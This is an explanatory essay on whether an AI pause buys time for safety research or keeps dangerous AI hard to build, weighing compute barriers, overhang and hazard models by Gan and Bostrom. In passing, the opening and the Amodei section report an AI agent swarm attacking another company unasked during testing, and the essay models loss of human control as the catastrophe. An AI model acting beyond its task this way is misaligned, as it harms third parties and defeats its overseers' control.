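# Whether an AI pause buys time for safety research or can keep dangerous AI hard to build

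## The two reasons for pausing, and what a barrier is

An AI pause is a halt to the development of more capable artificial intelligence, by one company, one country or all of them, for a fixed or indefinite period. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. People in the industry raised it again in 2026, after a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company, Hugging Face, without being asked to.

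People who want a pause give two reasons for it. The first is that safety research lags behind the growth of AI's abilities and could catch up if that growth stopped for a while. The second is that a pause might keep dangerous AI hard to build. Building it today takes a great deal of money, thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. These requirements are a barrier, because few organisations can meet them and outsiders have a fair chance of noticing any that try. Advocates often combine the two arguments, but each supports a different kind of pause and depends on different evidence.

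### Compute, training and inference

Developers measure computing power, or compute, either in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in numbers of AI chips, most of them graphics processors (GPUs). They use it for training and inference. Training creates a model by having software work through a large body of data and adjust billions of internal numbers, the model's weights, until the outputs improve. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at a given date, takes around $10^{26}$ operations, according to MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*. Running it takes far less compute. According to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), training such a model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while running it takes a cluster of only a few.

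Better methods and data let later developers reach the same ability with less compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. Barnett cites estimates that the compute required falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year.

A barrier is the money, chips, electricity and skill needed to build a model of a given capability. For most of the history of computing, the barrier to building today's AI was so high that nobody had to work to keep it there. Researchers at MIT FutureTech asked what Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, would have had to spend in the 1940s to train a present-day model on the machines of his time. They conclude that inefficient hardware, not a shortage of investment, held early researchers back. Engineers have lowered the barrier over the past eighty years, mostly while working toward other goals, and they are still lowering it.

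### Kinds of pause

A single company can pause on its own. OpenAI stopped training its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks in the summer of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. In November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had delayed a training run. A company can do this immediately, but its rivals can carry on. A national pause covers every developer under one government. A global pause covers all developers, and it needs inspectors because a state that stops will want proof that the others have stopped too. Barnett thinks almost any lasting restraint ends up needing that proof, because a country that slows down alone risks falling behind.

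Unlike a permanent ban, a pause ends either on a set date or when a condition is met, such as good evidence that the next model is safe.

The effect of a pause depends heavily on what it covers. A pause may stop only large training runs, usually those above a compute threshold (a legal limit on the operations in one run or on the chips in one place). It may also restrict chips, or the research that makes training cheaper. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, examines two measures by Anthropic. The company had delayed a pretraining run, the long first stage of training, by six weeks while its other research continued. In the group's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic also promised to try out a 14-day wait before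 using a new model for AI research. If it kept this up throughout the period of fastest progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later in the model. These figures come from a forecast with wide error bars, and nobody can check them yet. The mechanism is still plausible, because engineers who cannot start one run can spend the six weeks improving the next.

### Time for safety research

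The 2023 letter gave the time argument its best-known form. Its signatories wanted a public and verifiable halt of at least six months, and said laboratories should build more powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify the halt. The letter also set both a minimum duration and a condition of confidence, and there was little reason to expect six months of research to produce that confidence.

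Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not sign, as he could not see what anyone would do with the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) likens studying alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) in the 2023 models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Those models could not act coherently in the world, and they were not capable of much deception or of cyberattacks. Current models are capable of both, so researchers now have something to study. Amodei believes that spending “an extra year or two” on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. He changed his mind because AI systems have begun to help build their successors, and because the Hugging Face attack made him fear what a more capable swarm with the same faults could do. According to The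 Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants the time for more careful operations, longer testing and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

Amodei wants companies to pace AI development, meaning that they keep training models but take enough time over each to make it safe, and let outside evaluators confirm that it is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development “both infeasible and undesirable”, but his reason for slowing down is the same one others give for stopping. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, gives that reason as “Safety progress takes time.”

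People who accept the argument disagree about how much time is needed. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that the slowdown probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to open the way to one. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei's strategy makes sense only if operational excellence and moderate caution are enough, and he thinks Amodei asserts that they are more than he argues for it.

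None of these writers has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the risk. “A year or two” and “many years” are informed people's judgements, and which is closer to the truth determines whether one country could manage the pause alone or would need a treaty. The time could also be used for more than research. One commenter on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought a pause useful only to the extent that people used it to set up rules that would keep reducing risk after it ended.

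### Keeping dangerous AI hard to build

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought the 2023 letter asked for far too little. A week after it, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), an essay in Time, called for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no end date and no exemption for governments or armies. The proposal centres on a ceiling on the compute anyone may use to train a system, which governments would lower over the years to offset more efficient training algorithms. Yudkowsky also wanted governments to shut down the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

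Lowering the ceiling on training runs as methods improve is an example of the barrier argument. Under a fixed ceiling, a developer could do next year with a legal run what takes an illegal one today. But Yudkowsky also wanted the ceiling to buy time. More than sixty years had passed between the first proposal of artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023, and he thought making superhuman intelligence safe could very reasonably take at least half as long. On that estimate, the barrier would have to last thirty years or more while researchers solve the problem.

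Barnett, who works at MIRI, asks less of governments for now. He wants them only to keep the ability to order a halt later, and *The Closing Window* catalogues the developments that would take that ability away. His class of “catastrophically dangerous” models includes systems that could cause catastrophic harm directly, systems that could substantially help to build those, and any system that somebody could modify into either. He argues for stopping these models before anyone trains them, because training needs a very large number of chips in known places. The finished model is a file, around a terabyte for the top open models, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone.

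Governments could recover from some of the losses Barnett lists. A state that refuses inspectors this year may admit them next year, but chips that have scattered among many small owners would be difficult to gather again. He rates continued algorithmic progress, and the development or release of a dangerous model, as almost impossible to reverse. Barnett concedes that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and takes this as a reason to act early. It could also be a reason for doubt, since it is hard to write laws around a threshold that nobody can identify. He answers that the first steps, such as tracking chips and keeping their production in few hands, cost relatively little.

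Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, goes further than either of them and wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence, an AI more capable than all humans combined. He argued in September 2026 on Nate Hagens's podcast, The Great Simplification, that nobody will ever be able to control such an AI. He compares the attempt to building a perpetual motion machine, because the safety system would have to work without a single mistake, through every improvement the AI made to itself and against every malicious user. He regards this as an impossibility result and is still publishing proofs for people who remain unconvinced. His ban would still allow narrow tools, such as a model that only folds proteins. If he is right, more time for safety research won't make superintelligence controllable, and the only remaining reason to pause is to maintain a barrier to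 building it.

### Three costs, two directions

Disputes over whether AI is getting cheaper or dearer often come from people talking about different costs.

Reaching the frontier gets more expensive because the frontier keeps advancing. *75x more capable than the best human at AI research*, an undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the growth in training compute at about fivefold a year. This cost largely determines how many developers have to agree to a pause at the frontier for it to have any effect, and that number is currently small.

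Training a model of fixed capability gets cheaper over time. A developer in 2026 who wants only to match the best model of 2024 needs fewer operations than that model's developers did, and pays less for each. This is the cost that matters for dangerous abilities, because a model that can help someone design a pathogen is just as dangerous after better models exist.

Running an existing model is far cheaper still, and according to the forum post, the cost of running a model at a given level falls about tenfold a year. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model and a copy has got out, users pay only to run it, and limits on training don't affect that cost.

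All three can be true at once. In any given year, only a handful of companies may be able to afford frontier AI, while the frontier models of a few years earlier become affordable to universities and then to small firms.

### Why waiting does not raise the barrier

To say that a pause keeps dangerous AI hard to build can mean that the world need only wait while the barrier rises, or that governments must work to stop it falling. The cost that counts here is that of training to a fixed capability. In the simplest terms, the bill for compute after $t$ years is

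$$C(t) = \frac{C(0)}{(a \cdot h)^t}$$

where $a$ is the factor by which better methods cut the required operations each year, and $h$ is the factor by which a dollar buys more operations. The bill rises only if $a \cdot h$ is less than 1. Researchers do not as a rule forget how to train models efficiently, so $a$ stays at 1 or above, and any rise has to come from chips or electricity getting scarcer. With $a$ at 3, the bottom of Barnett's range, the price of an operation would have to triple every year merely to hold the bill level.

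On The Great Simplification, Hagens asked Yampolskiy whether shortages of the energy, metals and water that AI needs might bring on an AI winter and give people like him some time. Yampolskiy does not expect shortages to provide “decades of thinking time”. He said the field is so close to human-level AI that it will get there before shortages hold it back. Meanwhile, he said, the systems are becoming more efficient and the cost of tokens (the pieces of text that companies use to measure and charge for a model's work) is “basically collapsing”.

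His conclusion may well be right, but token prices are weak evidence for it, because they show that running models is getting cheaper, not that training a superintelligence is. According to a headline on gentic.news, a small AI news site, Yampolskiy calls human-level AI a question of cost and not of time. That claim is more relevant, but it doesn't include how fast the cost is falling.

Unless there is a severe shortage, then, the barrier lasts only if somebody maintains it. Governments can slow $a$ by restricting research and slow $h$ by restricting chips. They can also leave both alone and deter the forbidden run with inspections and penalties. Barnett thinks some restriction on research becomes necessary once restraint has to last more than a few months. Restricting research is a much larger demand than limiting data centres, because officials would have to decide which ideas people may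 work on.

### Two arguments, two different laws

A pause meant to give safety research more time would last until the research had produced good enough evidence of safety. It could cover only the training of stronger models and perhaps the use of AI to do AI research. It would have to let researchers experiment on current models, which Amodei thinks are the main reason the extra time is now worth having. It might let chip factories keep running, but that would create an overhang, the unused potential that builds up during a pause and could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends.

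A legislator who wanted a barrier would regulate chips first and then probably research. Existing models would matter less, and Barnett would let people keep running them as long as none is catastrophically dangerous. The legislator could not confidently set an end date for the law, because a model that is too dangerous to build this year will still be too dangerous in ten years unless someone has learned to build it safely or defend against it.

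The two laws can also conflict. Barnett hopes to limit only research that raises general capabilities. But much safety research consists of training models, altering them and seeing what they do, and a finding that makes a model more reliable often makes it more useful too. One commenter in the online discussion of Yudkowsky's essay suspected that a world unable to build large systems would learn nothing about their failures in thirty years. That is too strong if researchers keep the models that already exist, but it is a better objection to a barrier so strict that it also stops experiments.

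But each argument depends on the other. Amodei's plan to gain a year or two depends on a barrier against China. The Indian Express reports that he backs restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, which is the training of a cheaper model on a better one's outputs. Without such measures, competitors would gain the time that American companies gave up. And unless governments can stop algorithmic progress altogether, a barrier only delays the dangerous model, so its value depends on what people do with the delay.

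Yampolskiy sees no use in merely postponing dangerous AI, so his ban has to hold permanently while the cost of building it falls, which is the most demanding version of the task. Asked whether humanity could stop at simpler tools, he replied that not doing things is very easy. It is easy for people who agree with him, but the ban also has to bind people who don't, and they would need fewer resources each year to break it.

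## Models of what a pause is worth while compute keeps growing

A month of delay makes people safer only if that month's safety research removes more danger than existing models cause in the same time. Estimates such as Amodei's year or two are guesses about that balance. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, writes the balance as equations and asks whether a regulator could promise both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a ceiling and to delay AI progress by no more than a year, so that no rival overtakes.

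### One laboratory with growing compute

Gan models a single developer over a "takeoff period" that begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Capability, written $F$, rises from 0 to 1 over the period. The developer's compute doubles every six months whatever the regulator does. Without regulation, the developer uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 45 percent for serving customers and 5 percent for safety research.

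Capability research raises $F$. Quadrupling the compute doubles the pace of research, and stronger models also speed it up, tenfold by the end. Together, these effects speed up research 28-fold over the 18 months that takeoff lasts at full speed. The developer therefore takes 15.1 months to get halfway and less than three months to finish.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, $S$, which protects people from every later model. Gan scales $S$ so that adding $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) halves the danger. When safety research gets its usual 5 percent of compute, a month of it removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. Extra compute has diminishing returns, so if the developer moved all its compute into safety research, twenty times the usual amount, it would learn only 2.74 times as fast.

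The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and it can come about in two ways. State hazard is the risk per month of having a model of a given capability. Step hazard is the risk of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Gan takes this distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The total hazard in month $t$ is

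$$\lambda(t) = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}\right]e^{-S}$$

Here $h(F)$ is the state hazard of the current model, $k(F)$ is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, and $\dot{F}$ is the pace of progress. Safety knowledge reduces both hazards by multiplying them by $e^{-S}$. When a developer stops advancing, $\dot{F}$ is zero and the step hazard disappears, but the state hazard remains. Adding up $\lambda$ over the months gives a cumulative hazard $H$, and the probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$.

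Leaving safety knowledge aside, Gan adds up total risk by capability level instead of by month. Each level contributes its state hazard multiplied by the time the developer spends there, plus the step hazard of reaching it. According to Gan, Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner use the same accounting in a 2026 working paper on existential risk and growth, with one part of the risk coming from time and the other from progress. A developer that takes twice as long over the same advances doubles the risk that comes from time and leaves the risk from progress unchanged. Going slower is therefore safer only when people use the extra time to learn something that protects them.

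### What a year of safety research can do

Gan's regulator sets the ceiling on hazard at 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Without any safety knowledge, the last AI model of the takeoff would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month. That is about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve the hazard 5.8 times. If all compute goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the full reduction takes about 17 months.

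The time available is 30 months, made up of 18 for the takeoff at full speed and 12 for the delay the deadline allows. The 17 months needed are well within that, but the calculation leaves no compute for developing AI and takes the productivity of safety research as given. If a month of research gave only 0.57 times as much protection as Gan assumes, the 17 months would become 30. If it gave any less, no plan could meet both requirements.

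Gan's learn-then-replay plan does keep them, but it requires somewhat higher productivity. The developer stops advancing for 12 months and puts all its compute into safety research. It then follows the original development path at the original pace, a year late. By then its compute has quadrupled, so the same path takes one eighth of the compute instead of one half, leaving seven eighths for safety research. The plan works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. The gap between 0.57 and 0.69 comes mostly from step hazard, which at full pace is as large as the state hazard and so requires one more halving.

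With this plan the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The 75 percent figure uses the assumed productivity of safety research, while the 8 percent figure uses 0.69 of that productivity, the worst case in which the plan still works. At the assumed productivity, the plan's risk is 2 percent, so the published comparison understates the plan's benefit if the other assumptions are right.

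Under this plan, customers would get no service for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. The loss is that low only because services late in the five years are worth so much more than early ones. If the regulator could be sure of the assumed productivity, 7.5 months of learning would be enough, with a loss of 4.1 percent and a remaining risk of 8 percent. Neither version looks easy for a company to afford, because revenue from customers helps to pay for chips. In Gan's model, compute keeps doubling every six months even without customers.

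### Where the numbers come from

The main inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. The group's worked example assumes an 18-month takeoff with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. It puts the risk at about 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. It also assumes that a rival would take about a year to catch up.

Gan derives the productivity of safety research from the same example, treating the 40 percent regime as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, during which compute stands still. Lowering the risk from 75 to 40 percent in that year requires the productivity of 8.3 percent a month. The model isn't independent evidence that a pause works, because the belief that a year of delay nearly halves the risk is built into it. It does show what else someone with that belief has to accept, and which parts of the belief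 the result depends on.

The starting risk matters little for feasibility. Gan cites forecasters who put the risk of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. Rerunning the scenario with such figures leaves the thresholds at 0.57 and 0.69, provided the regulator lowers the ceiling in proportion. A 36-month takeoff lowers the thresholds to 0.50 and 0.59, but customers then lose 43 percent of their five-year services.

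Under Gan's plan, researchers do much of their learning on the weakest model of the whole period and rely on the lessons still holding for the strongest. If half of the knowledge stops being useful along the way, safety research would have to be 1.07 times as productive as the AI Futures Project's example implies, so the plan would fail by the group's own judgement. Nobody knows what fraction of today's safety methods will carry over to much stronger systems.

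### A pause that teaches nothing

If researchers learn nothing during a pause, as pessimists expect, then in Gan's model a pause late in the takeoff can only add risk, because people spend longer with the current model and gain no protection. This does not hold for an early pause.

The reason is that compute keeps growing while the developer waits. On resuming with its usual half of compute, it has more chips than it had when it stopped, and it passes each later level of capability faster than it otherwise would. If it would have reached capability $F$ at date $t_0(F)$ without the pause, it now does so at $t_p(F)$, where

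$$e^{\gamma t_p(F)} = e^{\gamma t_0(F)} + e^{\gamma z}\left(e^{\gamma\delta} - 1\right)$$

In this formula, $z$ is the month in which the pause starts, $\delta$ is its length, and $\gamma$ is the monthly growth of research capacity, about 0.058. A 12-month pause at the start moves the end of takeoff from month 18 to month 23.2, a delay of only 5.2 months.

During the pause, the early model adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard. The developer then passes through the later, more dangerous levels more quickly, which removes 0.201. Together, these changes lower the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, from 75 to about 70 percent, without any help from safety research. Pausing later adds more hazard because the developer waits with a more dangerous model. The two effects cancel for a pause that starts at month 12.8. Any later start raises the risk, and a pause at month 15 raises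 it by 7.7 percentage points.

This result offers little reassurance, because Gan assumes that an advance carries the same risk whether the developer makes it in a month or in a week. Gan cites Trammell and Aschenbrenner's point that catching up after a pause could add risk if hazard rises more than proportionally with speed. A rough calculation from Gan's figures suggests that if doubling the pace made each advance twice as dangerous, the same early pause would raise the probability of catastrophe by nearly 3 points instead of lowering it. The pause would break even if doubling the pace made each advance about 1.6 times as dangerous. Nobody has measured this effect, but an increase of that size is plausible because hurried engineers test less.

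When research does teach something, the case for an early pause becomes much stronger. For a short pause after which the developer simply repeats its old path, Gan gives the hazard saved per month as

$$v = mA - w$$

where $m$ is the knowledge gained in a month, $A$ is all the hazard still to come, and $w$ is the monthly hazard of standing still. At the start of takeoff this is $0.0861 \times 1.386 - 0.00235$, or about 0.117. The benefit is some fifty times the cost, so safety research would have to be fifty times less productive than assumed before such a pause did harm. By month 15.9 the advantage has gone. About two thirds of the hazard still lies ahead, but the current model has become so dangerous to wait beside that a month of learning no longer makes up for it.

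### Waiting has other victims

In Gan's model, the harm from waiting comes from AI that already exists. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what timing would be best for people alive now, and counts those who die of disease and old age while a superintelligence that might have saved them is on hold. About 170,000 people die every day. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will die without it.

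His simplest calculation takes people to have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 years if it arrives safely and medicine can hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it carries a probability $x$ of killing everyone, life expectancy rises when

$$(1 - x)\cdot 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any $x$ below about 97 percent. This compares launching now with never launching, and few advocates of a pause propose never. Bostrom therefore goes on to let safety work reduce the risk over time.

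Suppose a launch today would carry a 50 percent risk, and a year of safety work would cut that by a tenth, to 45 percent. If people have 40 years left to live on average, about 2.5 percent would die during the year of waiting. The average person's chance of survival would still rise from 50 to nearly 54 percent, so waiting would be worthwhile. If the initial risk were 20 percent, the same proportional cut would raise survival from 80 to 82 percent, but deaths during the year would bring it back to just under 80, so waiting would gain nothing.

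In Bostrom's fuller models, the best delay is usually under ten years, except when the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because the work is soon finished, and very slow progress does too because waiting reduces the risk little. The best delay is longer for people who care less about the distant future or are more averse to risking the life they have. It is shorter if the launch would greatly improve the quality of life.

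Bostrom then divides the period into a phase before the system exists and a phase when it exists but hasn't been deployed at scale. He expects a burst of safety progress at the start of the second phase, when researchers can study the real system. He expects the burst to last weeks to months, followed by fast progress for perhaps a year and then diminishing returns. On these assumptions, the best plan is often to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deployment. In many of his scenarios, developers should even speed up during the first phase. He also shows that setting a fixed launch date is worse than deciding based on safety tests, launching soon if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing.

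The best time to pause is at the beginning in Gan's model and near the end in Bostrom's. This is partly because Gan's main scenario lacks the burst of learning, but probably more because Bostrom assumes the catastrophe would come at launch, which makes a finished system fairly safe to study on the company's own computers. In Gan's model, a very capable system is dangerous from the day it exists, so pausing in month 16, when the developer already has one, does more harm than good. The Hugging Face attack is evidence for Gan's assumption because it happened during testing.

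Bostrom's delays are also shorter because he counts only people alive now. If he counted future generations, a catastrophe that prevented them from existing would weigh far more. He recalls arguing in 2003 that very long delays could be best from that wider view. According to a note at the head of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he left out the wider analysis for length, and other important factors affect which timeline would be best all things considered. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, and he thinks the race to superintelligence threatens his own chance of reaching 65. His objection applies even if only living people count, because an early launch is better for them only if the risk is low enough, or safety progress slow enough, that waiting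 wouldn't save more of them.

### The overhang

If a developer has more chips when it resumes training than it had before a pause, the extra chips are an example of an overhang. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that this made a pause dangerous. The proposals of the time would have stopped large training runs but not chip research. Belrose assumed that GPU price-performance doubles every two and a half years, so developers would get 16 times as much computing power per dollar after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could use the whole gain to train their next models.

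She worried that such a jump would make safety work harder. When each model is only a little stronger than the last, researchers can find and correct its faults, and use older, tested models to help check it. After a jump, they face a system far beyond anything they have worked with, and they may get only one attempt. She thought nearly all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI came from such sudden advances.

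Training compute at the frontier has been growing about fivefold a year, so the sixteenfold gain from ten years of better chips equals less than two years of ordinary growth. Better methods add to that gain. If they cut the required operations by a factor of 3 a year, the low end of the range Barnett cites, then a one-year pause that stops only training would still leave developers with about a fourfold gain when it ended, compared with a fifteenfold gain in a normal year. That is two doublings instead of nearly four, so developers could recover about half of the prevented progress as soon as the pause ended.

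One larger estimate comes from an online critic of pausing, who assumed that chips and methods each improve fourfold every year while budgets double, and multiplied these to get a factor of 32,000 after three years. But the same trends would produce the same increase without a pause, so on these assumptions the pause adds no progress. It delays three years of progress until the moment the pause ends, which is what Belrose objects to.

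Defenders of a pause answer that it would also slow progress in chips. AI companies are among the chipmakers' largest customers, and if they stopped buying for ever larger training runs, there would be less money for chip research, new factories and data centres, and fewer people would enter the field. This seems right for a long pause that everyone expects to last. The argument is weaker for a short pause, because chipmakers have already committed their investments and people would still buy GPUs for games and for running existing models. Running those models could take up a good part of the chips no longer used for training.

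Anyone who replies that a pause would slow chip production can't also count on the developer's compute fully quadrupling during the wait, as it does in Gan's plan. Slower growth would reduce safety moderately. In a simplified version of the scenario with only state hazard, Gan finds that the plan needs 3.3 percent more productivity than the theoretical minimum when compute doubles every six months, and 17 percent more when it doesn't grow at all. Customers would be worse off, because the replay would again take half of all compute.

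Governments could also include chips in the pause. Some supporters would rather restrict chip factories than training runs, arguing that nobody can quickly make up for a large factory that opens five years late. Belrose thought hardware research would be politically much harder to stop, since the same chips are used in consumer electronics and scientific computing. But restricting chips would both limit the overhang and maintain the barrier, which a pause on training runs alone does not do.

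A government could also end a pause gradually, by raising the permitted size of training runs in stages. Gan's replay is a strict version of this, in which the developer has four times the compute but must keep to the old pace. In Gan's scenario, the risk is 15 percent if the developer pauses for a year at the start, uses the freed compute for safety research, and then follows a replay. After a nearly identical pause, the risk is 20 percent if the developer resumes with its full share of compute, because it then has fewer months for safety research before the strongest models arrive. Belrose granted that a gradual end would help but expected governments to end a pause hastily or haphazardly. She also pointed out that even in a careful phase-out, the hardware legally available for training would improve faster than it would have without a pause.

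A pause that lasted until AI was safe would avoid the jump altogether. Belrose also opposed this kind of pause, because she thought enforcing it worldwide would need something close to a world government. In the discussion that followed, she put the chance of lasting tyranny at 30 to 40 percent if a global pause worked, and the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 1 to 2 percent. The AI Futures Project puts the risk of such a catastrophe at 75 percent. With estimates so far apart, the two sides would disagree about a global pause even if they agreed about the overhang.

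The harm from an overhang depends on how fast developers can use it up. They have to build data centres, get very large runs to work and learn from each model before designing the next. Some of this work takes as long after a pause as before it. In Gan's formula, a developer that pauses for a year and then resumes with its full share of compute gets through the second half of the capability range in 2.1 months instead of 2.9. It gains twelve months with the weakest models and loses about three and a half weeks with the strongest. That is a good trade unless researchers learn more from a week with a strong model than from three months with a weak one.

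### Whether safety research needs stronger models

Belrose similarly believed that a pause in 2023 would have forced researchers to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, which developers could already align "pretty well". She pointed to the years before 2020, when safety researchers had no general-purpose system to study and produced mainly theory and toy experiments. MIRI, then the leading group for theoretical work, has since said that its efforts failed. The techniques that made chatbots helpful and mostly harmless came from work on large models, and much of that work also made the models more capable. She expected a pause to bring back the earlier conditions, leaving researchers with no experiments to correct wrong ideas.

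Her critics didn't accept that polite chatbots showed progress on the hard problem. A model may learn to give answers people approve of without acquiring the goals they want it to have, and the difference might appear only when it is strong enough to act on its own goals. The early theorists' failure is also weak evidence that the problem was easier than they thought, since one would expect them to fail if it was as hard as they said. Others replied that researchers were far from understanding the models they already had. If researchers ever ran out of work on those models, governments could end the pause and let capabilities rise a little.

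Amodei's reason for not signing the 2023 letter was much the same as Belrose's, but by 2026 it had become one of his reasons for slowing down. The claim that safety research needs capable models counts against pausing at one level of capability and in favour of pausing at a later one. Deciding whether to pause also requires some idea of how much more researchers would learn from the next generation of models.

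Gan puts numbers on the choice between pausing now and developing further first. A developer takes a 12-month pause with extra safety research and then replays the rest of its path, and Gan looks for the best month to start:

| How safety research behaves | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally productive throughout, and knowledge lasts | 0 | 15% | 15% |
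| Three times as productive by the end, and knowledge lasts | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Equally productive throughout, and half of the knowledge is lost | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as productive by the end, and half of the knowledge is lost | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting for stronger models that make research three times as productive makes sense only if early lessons also become less useful over time. Even then, choosing the best month to start gains about 3 points, while the pause as a whole is worth 45 or more. On these figures, people who agree that a pause is worthwhile lose little by starting it somewhat too early and could lose more by starting too late, since the risk that builds up before a pause can't be undone afterwards.

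However, a threefold rise may be far too small. Belrose's description of the years before 2020 suggests that research on weak models yields almost nothing, and Bostrom's burst of progress might be much more than threefold. These claims and Gan's constant rate are all impressions of how the field works. The question would be easier to decide if somebody tested how well safety methods developed on one generation of models work on the next.

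### Slowing down instead of stopping

Some people who want more time would rather slow AI development than halt it. Researchers would then keep getting slightly stronger models to study, and nobody would have to decide when to stop or restart. One online proposal would spread a year of progress at the 2025 rate over five to ten years.

The objections to a slowdown are mainly practical. A halt is easier to write into law and to check than a slowdown, and the right speed is as hard to determine as the right date for a halt. A slowdown also still requires deciding when it is safe to continue, because developers who keep training stronger models are in effect assuming that it already is. A compromise would have developers stop until researchers understand the current models, advance by one step, and stop again.

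Gan compares four rules that each use up a year of delay. Compute floors are a slowdown that cuts capability research to about 8 percent of compute and raises safety research to 25 percent. Two other rules are 12-month pauses, one of which moves the freed compute into safety research while the other gives all compute to customers. The last rule requires developers to do their AI research with models almost two years old. The figures are percentage-point changes in the probability of catastrophe, which is 75 percent at full speed. Gan adjusted each rule to that row's assumption in the first three rows and kept the original settings in the last.

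| Safety research | Compute floors | Pause, compute to safety | Pause, compute to customers | Older models for research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As productive as assumed | −58.6 | −54.8 | −12.3 | −6.8 |
| A quarter as productive | −15.3 | −20.8 | −6.4 | +12.1 |
| Half of the knowledge is lost | −47.2 | −41.9 | −9.5 | +0.1 |
| Teaches nothing | +5.4 | −4.9 | −3.6 | +16.8 |

If safety research works as well as assumed, it hardly matters whether the developer slows down or stops. How it uses its chips matters much more, and a pause loses most of its benefit if the chips are used only to serve customers. The rule about older models does badly because it slows development most near the end, when each extra month is most dangerous.

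If safety research doesn't work, a slowdown makes things worse, because the developer spends longer at every level of capability without learning anything. An early pause still helps a little. People who distrust safety research should therefore prefer a pause to a slowdown, but only if they also believe that hurrying after the pause does no extra harm, which most of them probably don't.

In Gan's simulation, a risk ceiling also acts as a slowdown, since the developer slows just enough to keep the monthly hazard under the limit. This lowers total risk by 10.5 points at the assumed productivity but raises it by 24.5 points at a quarter of that productivity, because a lower monthly hazard can add up to more risk over many more months. Gan describes the simulated rule as one way to comply, not the best one. A monthly limit that sounds strict can still allow a large total risk. If the hazard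 stayed exactly at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months, the probability of catastrophe would be 77 percent.

### Growing compute helps rivals too

Gan's model represents rivals only by limiting the delay to 12 months, and it leaves agreements between countries to a companion paper. But growth in compute would help competitors as well as the leading developer. Each stage of the original path takes a fixed amount of research compute. After a year, the leader has four times as many chips and can supply that amount with an eighth of them. By the same reckoning, a competitor with a quarter of the leader's compute could then follow the path using half of what it has. After two years, a sixteenth of the leader's compute would be enough. The competitor would also have to know the methods, and the safety knowledge from the leader's pause would protect the public only if the competitor applied it.

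How far this lowers the barrier depends on why compute grows. Part of the growth comes from better chips, which anybody can buy unless governments prevent it. The rest comes mainly from companies spending more, and a small developer doesn't get the leader's budget by waiting. If compute doubles every six months and price-performance doubles every two and a half years, as Gan and Belrose assume, better chips account for about a fifth of the doublings. A pause that covers only training runs doesn't stop chips or methods from improving.

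## Chip prices, energy efficiency and power supply

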